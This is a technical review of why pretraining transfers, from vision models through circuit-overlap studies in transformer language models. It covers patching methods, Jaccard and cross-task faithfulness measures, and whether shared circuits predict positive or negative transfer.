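ResNet-50 gained very little from pretraining on the two largest datasets, and on lymph node tissue the scale of the weights accounted for nearly all of the gain. On the skin images, which resemble ImageNet most, scale alone lowered the score, while the full weights raised it by 0.13. The transformer gained substantially from the full weights on every dataset, and scale always accounted for less than a fifth of that gain. Matsoukas and colleagues therefore regard the earlier result as an isolated case that arises when a dataset is large and unlike ImageNet.

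They suggest that transformers depend more on reuse because their design builds in fewer assumptions about images, such as the importance of nearby pixels. Most of the benefit came from the early layers, and the first five of the transformer's twelve blocks did about as well as the whole network. Even strong evidence of feature reuse therefore need not mean that the later layers, where one would expect features for whole objects, are being reused.

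### Shuffled images and a common region

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, altered the images of the new task rather than the pretrained weights. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on 50,000 images each of photographs, clip art, quick drawings and chest X-rays. Pretraining helped in every case, and raised accuracy on clip art from 57.9% to 74.3%. They then cut the photographs, clip art and drawings into square blocks and shuffled the blocks. Smaller blocks leave less for high-level features to detect, and shuffling one-pixel blocks preserves only the pixel values, not their arrangement.

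On photographs and clip art, the pretrained networks' relative advantage in accuracy shrank as the blocks got smaller, as expected from feature reuse, but drawings showed no such pattern. The pretrained networks also learned at a fairly steady speed whatever the block size, while networks with random weights slowed drastically as the blocks got smaller. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that feature reuse matters a great deal, but that low-level statistics also contribute, especially to speed. This experiment cannot separate the effect of those statistics from the effect of weight scale, because shuffling the images leaves the scale of the pretrained weights intact.

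Neyshabur and colleagues also compared the finished networks. On X-rays, two networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint had a CKA similarity of 0.67 in the first layer, 0.82 in the next block and 0.16 in the last. For two networks trained from random weights, the score was below 0.01 everywhere except the last block, where it was 0.04. They take this as evidence that the fine-tuned networks reuse the same features, but a common starting point would produce some similarity whether or not the features were useful. The near-zero scores are surprising, given the very high CKA that Cui and colleagues later found between the first layers of random networks. The ranking of the two pairs is probably more reliable than the scores themselves.

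The most influential experiment in the paper concerns the loss landscape, which is the network's loss as a function of all its weights. The researchers took two trained networks and tested a series of mixtures,

mixture = (1 − λ)·(weights of the first network) + λ·(weights of the second network),

with λ running from 0 to 1. If performance stays good all the way along, the two networks lie in the same low-loss region, or basin. Networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint had no barrier between them. Networks trained from random weights did, even if they had started from identical random weights, which made the barrier only slightly smaller. A common starting point is therefore not enough, and some training has to come before the runs separate. Networks fine-tuned on different collections, such as photographs and clip art, also appeared to share a basin, and mixing their weights improved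 performance midway.

Later work treats this finding as a common pattern with exceptions. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that a low-loss straight line between two networks typically requires either shared early training or reordering units to align them. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) cautions that arbitrary fine-tuned checkpoints may not mix safely. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) overstates the finding by restating it as a theorem. Neyshabur and colleagues observed it in experiments with ResNet-50 but did not prove it.

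A good starting region is harder to separate from feature reuse as an explanation for the gain than weight scale is, because the weights in that region also encode the pretrained features, and those features may be what makes the region good. But a shared starting region does explain why networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint resemble each other, so their resemblance is weak evidence about whether the features caused the gain.

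Pretraining also seems to speed up learning and improve final accuracy for partly different reasons, so an explanation of the faster learning may not explain the better accuracy. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned from checkpoints saved at different times during pretraining. The benefit to speed levelled off around the tenth checkpoint, while accuracy on photographs and clip art continued to improve until about the sixtieth.

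### Similarity and the best number of layers to freeze

If internal similarity predicts transfer, it should help a developer decide how much of a pretrained network to keep. Gerace, Doimo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Optimal transfer protocol by incremental layer defrosting* with artificial copies of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The crudest copy reproduced only average pixel values, a better one also reproduced how pixels vary together, and the best came from a network trained to compress and reconstruct the photographs. All had the same classes as the original, so only the images differed.

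The researchers trained a network on one of the copies, froze its first layers, reset the remaining layers to new random weights and trained those on real CIFAR-10 photographs, varying the number of frozen layers. With 384 real photographs per class, it was best to freeze no layers after training on the crudest copy, an intermediate number after the better copy, and most of them after the best copy. With more real photographs, the best number of frozen layers fell. In a separate test with breast cancer images, freezing the best number of layers gave about the same accuracy as freezing all but the last layer and using ten times as much data.

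To relate this to similarity, Gerace and colleagues trained separate networks from scratch on each copy and on the real photographs, then gave them all the real test images. For each image i, they found its nearest neighbour j according to the network trained on the copy. They then counted how many images were closer to i than j was, according to the network trained on real photographs. If nᵢ is this count and N is the number of images, then

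information imbalance = (2 / N²)·(n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N).

The measure is near 0 if the first representation predicts which images are neighbours in the second, and near 1 if the first contains no information about those neighbours. Unlike CKA, its value can depend on which network is treated as the first.

For the best copy, the networks matched closely until the last few layers. For the better copy, they began to diverge at about the tenth layer, and for the crudest they differed markedly. This agreed qualitatively with how many layers the researchers could freeze without losing accuracy, and CKA and neighbour overlap gave similar results. But the researchers could not find a practical rule for choosing the number of layers to freeze without testing the options on the new task. A rule based on similarity alone would be unreliable, because the best number depends on how much new data is available,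 which does not affect the similarity between two finished networks. The scores also compare separate networks, so they do not test premise 1.

Distance between weights was no better a guide to transfer. The first-layer weights learned from the better copy and from the real photographs were far apart. Gerace and colleagues then retrained on the real photographs with a penalty that pulled the first ten layers towards the weights learned from the copy. As the penalty grew, the weights moved close together, but accuracy hardly changed. Very different weights can therefore be replaced by a compatible set with almost no loss of accuracy.

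In *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better*, Nayman, Golbert and colleagues (2022) also found that more similarity to a good model was not always better. They fine-tuned a network pretrained without labels on ImageNet's labels to varying degrees. The fine-tuned network transferred best when its CKA with the original network was about equal to its CKA with a network trained on labels from the start. Across 40 models, ImageNet accuracy predicted transfer better when multiplied by a measure of the diversity of each model's weights. This measure uses only the pretrained network, not the new task.

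### Vision transformers since 2024

The experiment that most clearly separates transfer from feature similarity uses vision transformers. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) gave a new network only the attention patterns of a pretrained one, which specify how much each image patch draws on every other patch. The new network learned everything else starting from random weights.

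On ImageNet, a network trained from scratch reached 83.0% accuracy and a fine-tuned one reached 85.7%. A new network forced to use the pretrained attention patterns reached 85.1%, and one trained to imitate them reached 85.7%, the same as fine-tuning. But when measured by CKA, the imitating network's features were about as different from the fine-tuned network's as those of a network trained from scratch. A researcher who looked only at CKA would have concluded that nothing had carried over. Attention patterns are also internals, so premise 1 could be true of them but false of the features.

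The result depended on the pretraining and fine-tuning data being similar. On iNaturalist 2017, a collection of plant and animal photographs, training from scratch reached 49.7% accuracy, imitating the attention patterns reached 69.3%, and fine-tuning all the weights reached 75.9%. So the pretrained features were useful when the new images differed from the pretraining images.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a second condition in a later replication, *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, which tested 20 pretrained networks from 11 families. Transfer from seven families improved the new network's accuracy over training from scratch, by up to 13.9 points. Transfer from the other four, which include the widely used CLIP and DINOv2, reduced it by up to 5.1 points. These four had architectural parts that the new network lacked. Adding the missing parts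 with random weights made transfer from all four beneficial, although the same parts lowered accuracy in a network trained from scratch. As with the co-adapted layers of 2014, whether an internal mechanism is useful depends on the rest of the network.

Qin and colleagues also started networks with only the pretrained attention weights or only the pretrained MLP weights, and then trained every layer. Attention weights raised the score of one pretrained network by 5.7 points but lowered the scores of two others by 1.6 and 0.9 points. MLP weights helped all three, by 11.7, 3.9 and 4.4 points. *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* (2026) reports a similar contrast for transformers that use a form of attention that needs less compute: copied attention weights could do worse than random ones, while copied MLP weights supplied most of the benefit of pretraining. Attention patterns may be enough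 under favourable conditions, but MLP weights appear to be easier to move between designs.

Starting weights affect a transformer's accuracy even when they contain no learned visual features. In one comparison in *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (2026), pretraining on standard ImageNet from better-chosen random weights led to about the same final accuracy as pretraining on a much larger version of ImageNet from ordinary starting weights. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025) reports that briefly training vision transformers on abstract, computer-generated data with no images raised their later accuracy on image tasks by an average of 3.4 points over ordinary random weights. This training also led to higher accuracy than starting weights designed to imitate the weight patterns of trained transformers.

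The networks had not yet learned any visual features, so the gain cannot come from reusing them. *Procedural Core* (2026), which compresses the results of such training into a small set of reusable weights, attributes the benefit to basic computations shared across tasks and kinds of data. That would still be a form of sharing, but to confirm it, researchers would have to identify the computations and show that the network uses them on both kinds of data.

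## Measuring the overlap between two circuits

Circuit analysis tries to identify the computations that two tasks share and to show that the network uses them for both. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) does this for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a small language model. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went to the park, and Ben gave a ball to" and should continue with "Anna". In Coloured Objects, it reads a list such as a red cup, a green book and a blue pen, and should name the colour of one item. The texts look quite different, but 78% of the attention heads in the two circuits were the same. Whether this means that the tasks share a mechanism depends on how the researchers found the circuits and what they counted as overlap.

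### How researchers find a circuit

The search starts with pairs of inputs that differ as little as possible but have different answers. The clean input might be the sentence above, and the corrupted input would then end "and Anna gave a ball to", which makes "Ben" the right answer. The researcher also needs a metric, usually how much higher the model scores the clean answer than the corrupted one.

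In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on both inputs and stores every activation, then runs the clean input again with one component's activation replaced by the one from the corrupted run. If the preference for "Anna" falls sharply, that component carries information the answer depends on. Setting the activation to zero would be simpler, but it can put the network in a state that never occurs normally, and the network can then break even if the component is unimportant.

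The same test works for an edge, a connection that carries one component's output to a later component. Merullo and colleagues used a version called path patching, which changes what one head contributes to a chosen later component while keeping its other effects fixed. They started from the heads that directly affect the output and worked backwards.

Testing edges one at a time is slow, because even GPT-2 Small has 32,491 of them. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates every effect at once:

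estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient.

The gradient, measured on the clean run, is the rate at which the score changes with the input to the receiving component. EAP assumes the score keeps changing at that rate all the way to the corrupted value. Suppose the score equals an activation up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. If the clean activation is 2 and the corrupted one is 0, patching lowers the score from 1 to 0. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

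Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. In the example, the gradient is 1 along half of the path and 0 along the other half, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate becomes −2 × 0.5 = −1, which is correct. This method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), usually needs only five blends.

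The researcher then keeps the components or edges with the largest effects, so errors matter most near the cut-off. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes an attention head that ranks 7th for IOI by actual patching but 27th by the gradient estimate. A circuit made of the top 20 heads by the gradient estimate would wrongly leave it out.

The last step is to check that the circuit is faithful, meaning that it can do the task without the rest of the network. The researcher lets the circuit's edges carry clean activations and gives every other edge its corrupted activation:

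faithfulness = (score with only the circuit clean − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score).

A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the model on corrupted inputs. Values can exceed 1 if the excluded edges were pushing the model away from the right answer. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP's circuit for subject–verb agreement was completely unfaithful until it had about 1,000 edges, although other methods did much better with fewer. Unlike EAP, those methods gave a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block.

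### The heads behind the 78%

In IOI, early heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Inhibition heads then reduce how much later heads, called mover heads, attend to the repeated name, and the mover heads copy the other name to the output. A negative mover head also lowers the repeated name's score directly. In Coloured Objects, early heads again detect a repetition, this time of the object in the question. Content gatherer heads collect information about the question, and mover heads copy a colour. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 belong to both. The other seven are three inhibition heads and a negative mover head, which are only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherer heads, which are only in the Coloured Objects circuit.

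GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they attended to right and wrong colours alike. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. This raised accuracy to 93.7% and caused no new mistakes.

Part of this gain is unsurprising because the negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to the wrong answers should help regardless of the rest of the circuit. This edit alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Editing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, which is better evidence of a shared mechanism because most of the effect had to pass through the mover heads. As expected from the IOI circuit, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to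 the correct answer roughly tripled. The connection between inhibition and mover heads therefore seems to work the same way in both tasks. However, the edit requires knowing the wrong answers. The experiment also involved no training, so it does not test transfer.

The circuits may overlap in their last steps only because the answers take a similar form, since both tasks end by copying a word from the text. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) likewise acknowledges that its comparison of two tasks with yes-or-no answers could not separate shared reasoning from shared processing of the answer.

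### Three measures of overlap

The Jaccard index, which neighbour overlap also uses, works for circuits as well:

J(A, B) = (number of components in both circuits) / (number in at least one).

The 78% is a Jaccard index, 25 divided by 32. Researchers can also compute it over edges instead of components. Either way, the index counts each component or edge equally, regardless of how much the task depends on it.

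An ablation map keeps the size of each effect. The researcher removes each component in turn and records how much the score on a task drops. The list of drops is the task's ablation map, and one simple way to compare two maps is

difference(A, B) = average over components of |drop on A − drop on B|.

If removing a head lowers the addition score by 60 points and the subtraction score by 2, that head adds 58 to the sum of differences, even if both circuits include it. This measure doesn't need a cut-off for circuit membership, but the two tasks' scores must be comparable. Removing a component can also lower both scores equally even when the model uses that component differently in each task.

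Cross-task faithfulness tests whether one task's circuit can do another task. The researcher runs the model on task A, corrupts every edge outside task B's circuit, and applies the faithfulness formula to the score on A. Both the clean and the corrupted inputs come from A, and only the list of edges comes from B. Unlike the other two measures, the result depends on which circuit is tested on which task. If B's circuit has ten edges and includes all five edges of A's circuit, the Jaccard index is 0.5 both ways, but B's circuit could probably do task A while A's circuit might be unable to do task B.

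Hanna and colleagues compared Jaccard overlap with cross-task faithfulness for nine tasks in GPT-2 Small. The correlation was 0.86 when they counted components and 0.83 when they counted edges. Much of it came from task pairs with very high or very low overlap, and moderate overlap predicted little. The circuits for naming a country's capital and for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other gems") had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. The circuits for two variants of a number-comparison task had a similar overlap, 0.64, but each worked well on the other variant.

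A Jaccard index alone would not show the difference between these two pairs. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction, but not necessarily the direction with higher cross-task faithfulness.

### Components that matter for every task

A high overlap may mean only that some components are necessary for almost every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests this with six tasks on five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a school science exam. The researchers found circuits with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which changes the rules for calculating the gradient. The circuits consist either of attention heads and whole MLP blocks or of individual MLP neurons.

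Each example's circuit was the top 10% of units for that example, and the task's circuit contained the units that appeared in at least half of 1,000 such circuits. At the component level, the task circuit typically covered 88.6% of an example's circuit with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP, so largely the same components recurred across inputs. Removing these components usually did more harm than removing a random set of the same size and composition, although the difference was small for Boolean logic.

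To find out whether a circuit was specific to its task, the researchers compared two kinds of damage:

specificity gap = (drop on A after removing A's circuit) − (average drop on A after removing another task's circuit).

| | EAP-IG, components | RelP, components | EAP-IG, neurons | RelP, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical share of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
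| Specificity gap, in percentage points of accuracy | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

At the component level, removing the circuit for a science exam damaged addition almost as much as removing the addition circuit did. By contrast, removing a task's own neurons damaged it far more than removing another task's neurons did, but few neurons recurred across examples of the same task. The pattern held when the researchers replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros. In the one model where they tested sparse autoencoder features, the features were about as specific as neurons and recurred only slightly more often.

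The composition of the circuits explains much of this. In the two Gemma 2 models, 93.5% and 98.5% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks. Each circuit had about 24 components, and each model has only 26 MLP blocks. Two circuits of 24 MLP blocks each would share at least 22 blocks, so their Jaccard index would be at least 0.85 whatever the tasks were. The circuits of two tasks shared 83% of their combined components in one Gemma model and 88% in the other, compared with 45% to 49% in the Llama and Qwen models.

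A small gap could also arise if removing any large circuit ruined the model completely, leaving no room for a difference. The researchers therefore used smaller circuits, whose components appeared in every example, and split each pair into shared components and components that belonged to only one circuit. On every task except addition, removing the shared components did the most damage. Removing the components found only in a task's own circuit generally hurt other tasks at least as much as that task. But the components found only in addition's circuit accounted for 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Addition therefore seems to have some components of its own, and a count of overlapping components would have understated this.

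This weakens the usual inference from overlap to a shared algorithm, but doesn't prove that related tasks use separate algorithms. A general-purpose MLP block is still shared, and training on one task could change it in a way that affects another. Such general-purpose components probably account for less of the 78% overlap than of most overlap figures, because Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, not MLP blocks.

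The circuits also differed more between methods than between tasks. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Someone who used one method for addition and the other for subtraction could conclude that the tasks share little, even if the network handled them identically.

### Different circuits with the same function

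Low overlap can be equally misleading. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and changed only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed set. The model read a random sequence of words, then the first few words again, and had to supply the word that had followed them the first time. The researchers found circuits with ACDC, a method that tests edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. Five Pythia models and five word sets, with three repetitions of each combination, gave 75 circuits.

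Circuits from different frequency bands had an average edge overlap of 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. Repeating the search on new examples from the same band gave an overlap of only 0.39 in the largest model, so most of the disagreement came from the search itself. The difference between bands was real but tiny, which makes the 0.37 weak evidence that the largest model copies rare and common words in different ways.

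Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the edges found for only one band helped that band more than the others. They started with the edges common to all five sets, added the edges unique to one, and measured how much accuracy improved. The average improvement on the other sets was 81% to 97% of the improvement on the set the added edges came from. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five sets recovered almost all of the full circuit's accuracy. In the same models, they also replaced the internal state at the final position of a late layer with the state from another input. The model then gave the other input's answer at least 94% of the time, whether the two inputs came from the same band or different ones. In a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, they likewise found circuits that differed in structure but worked across bands.

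They attribute this to redundancy. If a network has several routes to the same answer, a search that removes edges one by one can discard any route as long as another remains. Small differences in the data then determine which route the search keeps. So a low Jaccard index between the addition and subtraction circuits would not show that premise 1 is false.

These tests could detect separate mechanisms when they existed. The researchers trained small transformers on a task in which a cue at the start determined whether the model should copy from the text or answer from a memorised table. In six of these networks, ablation confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.14 for random circuits of the same sizes, and edges found for one rule did not help with the other.

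A single circuit can also contain more than one mechanism. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about which object was in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. But the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit for the box questions alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit was faithful to both tasks because it combined edges from two separate circuits.

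Rai and colleagues found signs of the same problem within single tasks. They made variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. Only one circuit did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. The median edge overlap was 0.54, 0.55 and 0.45 respectively, so overlap could not distinguish pairs where both circuits transferred from pairs where only one did. The circuit a researcher finds for addition may therefore depend on which addition problems they chose.

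### Linguistic and arithmetic circuits

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, measured both kinds of overlap on ten tasks in five models. They chose the tasks to separate the ability a task requires from how its text looks. In some tasks, the model had to give the result of a sum in digits or in words. In others, it was given the same sums but only had to convert digits into words or words into digits. Two more tasks tested parsing. In one, the model had to identify which part of an expression to calculate first, and in the other, which word was the head of the innermost phrase in a short sentence.

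The overlap in edges was generally low, but it was relatively high between sums in digits and sums in words, and between the two conversion tasks. It was not high between calculating a sum and converting the same sum, so the circuits seem to reflect what the model has to do more than the symbols it reads. Cross-task faithfulness showed larger differences between tasks than edge overlap did. The table gives some of the results for Qwen3-8B, with circuits made of the top 2.5% of edges.

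| Circuit found for | Sums in digits | Digits to words | Parsing a sum | Parsing a sentence | Subject–verb agreement | Naming a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Digits to words | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Parsing a sum | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| Parsing a sentence | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 | 0.10 |
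| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Naming a category | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.31 | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

Kisako and colleagues conclude that linguistic and arithmetic circuits are largely separate. The best support comes from the two parsing tasks, which were designed to have as much in common as possible, yet neither circuit worked well on the other task. The separation is clearer in one direction. The circuit for sums was almost useless for subject–verb agreement and for naming categories, but the circuit for naming categories scored 0.29 on sums, about half the sums circuit's own score. Without results for random circuits of the same size, it is hard to know whether 0.29 reflects shared mechanisms or is what almost any circuit would score.

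Some results also depend on how much of the answer is scored. The circuit for subject–verb agreement did nearly as well on parsing a sum as the circuit for sums did, 0.31 against 0.36. But the researchers scored only the first token of the answer in the main experiment. When they scored the whole answer, most of the linguistic circuits did worse on this task.

The results depended partly on circuit size. At the fixed size, the circuit for converting digits to words scored 0.48 on sums, even though conversion requires no calculation. The researchers also tried the smallest circuit for each task that scored at least 0.85 on that task. The conversion circuits then did worse on other tasks, probably because the fixed-size versions had included edges that conversion did not need. The broad separation between language and arithmetic remained.

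Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few important edges may support several tasks, in which case low edge overlap would underestimate how much the tasks have in common. They also used only one method to find circuits, EAP-IG, which is a limitation because different methods have disagreed in other studies.

### What to compare an overlap figure with

Two random circuits will share some components, and more if the circuits are large. If circuits A and B contain n_A and n_B of a network's N components, then

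expected number shared by chance = n_A × n_B / N.

Merullo and colleagues found circuits with 29 and 28 of GPT-2 Medium's 384 attention heads. Two random sets of those sizes would share about two heads, for a Jaccard index of about 0.04, far below the 0.78 they found. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) applies a formal version of this test to circuits of ten heads and finds that about 95% of random pairs overlap by 0.05 or less. The overlap expected by chance rises quickly with circuit size, to about 0.33 for two random circuits that each contain half of the network.

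Beating chance is a weak requirement, though, because components that serve every task will push almost any pair above it. In the nine-task comparison by Hanna and colleagues, every pair had a component overlap of about 0.25 or more, yet most pairs of unrelated tasks had a cross-task faithfulness near zero. A better baseline is the overlap between tasks that should have little in common, measured in the same model with the same method and circuit size. If addition and subtraction overlap by 0.60 and addition and a science exam by 0.56, the 0.60 is very weak evidence of components specific to arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues mention one contrasting task, choosing a later year, whose circuit had essentially no heads in common with the IOI circuit, but they made that comparison in GPT-2 Small, not in the model where they found the 78% overlap.

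The search also needs a baseline. Repeating it on new examples of the same task shows how much two circuits differ when the task has not changed, which gives a reference point for the overlap between tasks. Checking the result with a second search method helps only if that method's circuits are faithful. Bayat Makou and colleagues found an overlap of 0.28 to 0.60 between ACDC and EAP-IG circuits of the same size. But in the four larger models, the EAP-IG circuits answered at most 15% of the problems correctly, while the ACDC circuits answered at least 88%, so some of the disagreement came from the EAP-IG circuits' failure to perform the task.

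The level of detail can change the conclusion even when the method stays the same. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that different tasks overlapped much more in components than in edges, because they used the same components but connected them differently. The result of a faithfulness test can also change if the test keeps all the outgoing edges of each selected component instead of only the selected ones. This looser test raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points for the edges that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in all five sets of words. Merullo and colleagues counted heads, so their 78% overlap does not show how many connections the two tasks share. Their edit to the inhibition heads tested one of those connections directly.

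## Whether tasks that share circuits transfer more

Few studies measure both the overlap between two tasks' circuits and the transfer between the tasks. Two such studies seem to disagree. More sharing between tasks was associated with better transfer in one and with more damage in the other.

### Sharing and transfer in small transformers

Cai and colleagues trained transformers with six layers and six attention heads per layer on a short main task and one or two longer helper tasks in the same run. One of several combinations was addition with subtraction.

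| Main task | Longest in training | Helper tasks | Longest in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 16 digits | Addition without carrying; marking where carries occur | 32 digits |
| Addition | 16 digits | Subtraction | 32 digits |
| Addition | 8 digits | Multiplication with written steps | 16 digits |
| Copying a string | 16 characters | Finding what followed an earlier occurrence of a substring | 32 characters |
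| Reversing a string and swapping upper and lower case | 16 characters | Reversing; swapping case | 32 characters |
| Tracing a search through a maze | 32 nodes | Finding the shortest path | 64 nodes |

Networks trained on the main task alone did badly on longer inputs. With a helper task, the best runs extended the main task beyond its training length, often about as far as the helper reached. The helper had to be related to the main task. For example, reversing strings did not help with plain copying but did help with the task that combines reversing and swapping case. Where the main task had two helpers, removing either one weakened the transfer.

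To follow transfer during training, Cai and colleagues defined the generalisation gap:

gap = average, over the test lengths, of the difference in accuracy between the helper task and the main task.

Suppose a network subtracts perfectly at 8, 16, 24 and 32 digits, and its accuracy on addition at those lengths is 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.2. The gap is the average of the differences, 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which is 0.3. A smaller gap usually means better transfer, though a network that fails completely at both tasks also has a gap of zero.

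The researchers then measured how differently the network handled the two tasks at successive checkpoints. One measure adds up the differences between each head's attention patterns on the two tasks, and the other compares the tasks' ablation maps. In the arithmetic groups, both differences tended to shrink as the gap shrank. In the string groups, only the difference between ablation maps followed the gap. A head can attend to different places in two tasks and still be equally important to both, so the ablation maps are probably the better measure of how much the tasks share circuits.

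This is good evidence that sharing and positive transfer can go together, but it doesn't show which causes which. Training progress could drive both curves. But accuracy on additions of 17 to 32 digits rose and fell sharply during training, so progress is unlikely to be the whole explanation if the maps also followed those swings. Another possible cause is that the network learns to handle positions well, which might help it both extend to longer inputs and use the same heads for both tasks. Transfer was weaker in most groups when the researchers removed rotary position encoding, which makes attention sensitive to the distance between tokens.

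The two curves may even be linked by how the maps are calculated. Ablation cannot lower accuracy below zero, so at any length where a network subtracts well but cannot add, the addition map is almost blank and the subtraction map is not. The maps then differ whichever heads the network uses, and they can become more alike simply because addition improves. In the control pair, addition and copying, neither measure followed the gap. This is only weak evidence against the problem, because there was no transfer between those tasks and the gap probably varied little.

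Comparing separate runs would avoid some of these problems. In each group, some of the five runs transferred well and others hardly at all. If the runs that shared more heads early in training later transferred better, training progress could not explain the difference. Intervening on the shared heads would be better still, but Cai and colleagues did not try this.

### An addition circuit inside a subtraction network

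In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained small networks to add almost perfectly, copied the weights into larger networks, and trained those on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. Most of the 14 networks that started this way quickly became accurate at both operations.

The researchers then looked for the inherited parts in one of the finished networks, counting each head or MLP block at each token position as a separate node. Of 48 inherited nodes, 42 contributed to addition, 40 to subtractions with a positive answer and 29 to subtractions with a negative answer. A node that originally added two digits typically learned to subtract them as well.

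Some runs reset the inherited weights to their original values every 100 training steps, either in the heads alone or in both the heads and the MLP blocks, and these networks did worse. This suggests that training had to change the addition circuit before it could be used for subtraction, as premise 2 of the popular explanation requires. But fixing a large part of any network makes learning harder, so testing this would require comparison runs that fixed the same number of other weights.

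It is also unclear how much subtraction gained from addition. Networks trained on both operations from random weights also became accurate and used many nodes for both. Only two of the seven networks trained on subtraction alone met the researchers' standard of fewer than ten errors in a million problems. This suggests that addition helps, but the networks trained on both operations usually had an extra layer, which could also explain the difference.

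### More overlap, more damage

Li and colleagues found the opposite association in their four fine-tuned language models. They used two datasets each for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. After fine-tuning a model on one dataset, they tested it on the four datasets from the other two kinds of task, which gave 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks. They used edge attribution patching to estimate the 400 most important edges for each task, and compared these edges within each pair.

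Performance on the second task generally fell, and fell further where the overlap was greater. This held in all four models, with a correlation of 0.5 in GPT-2 Small. However, the 24 pairs come from only six datasets, so one unusually disruptive dataset affects four of them. The researchers also looked for the important edges in models they had already fine-tuned, so the overlap may partly result from that training.

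The same study includes pairs of similar tasks, and most of these pairs showed gains. The table shows the results for two of the models, with gains measured relative to each model's score before fine-tuning.

| Trained on → tested on | Llama-3.2-1B: overlap | Llama-3.2-1B: gain | Llama-2-7B: overlap | Llama-2-7B: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: Yelp → SST-2 | 39.8% | 52.2% | 16.8% | 94.5% |
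| Sentiment: SST-2 → Yelp | 40.5% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 89.2% |
| Questions: SQuAD → CoQA | 30.8% | 197.7% | 45.5% | 27.8% |
| Questions: CoQA → SQuAD | 31.8% | 312% | 51.3% | 64.3% |
| Translation: KDE4 → Tatoeba | 30.3% | 4.5% | 31.8% | 11.4% |
| Translation: Tatoeba → KDE4 | 32.5% | 76.8% | 29.3% | 9.3% |

In Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits for dissimilar tasks overlapped by about 20% to 35%, and training on one task usually reduced performance on the other. Pairs of question-answering datasets and pairs of translation datasets had overlaps in the same range, but training on one dataset improved performance on the other. Overlap therefore did not determine whether transfer helped or hurt. It was also a poor guide to the size of the gains. In Llama-2-7B, training on SST-2 nearly doubled the score on Yelp, although their circuits overlapped by only 8%. Part of that gain may come from learning to answer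 with a sentiment label, which need not involve much of the circuit for judging sentiment.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the shared components were responsible for the damage. They froze the components that two dissimilar tasks had in common, fine-tuned the rest of the model on the first task and retested it on the second. In all nine combinations, across two models, performance on the second task was 2% to 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning.

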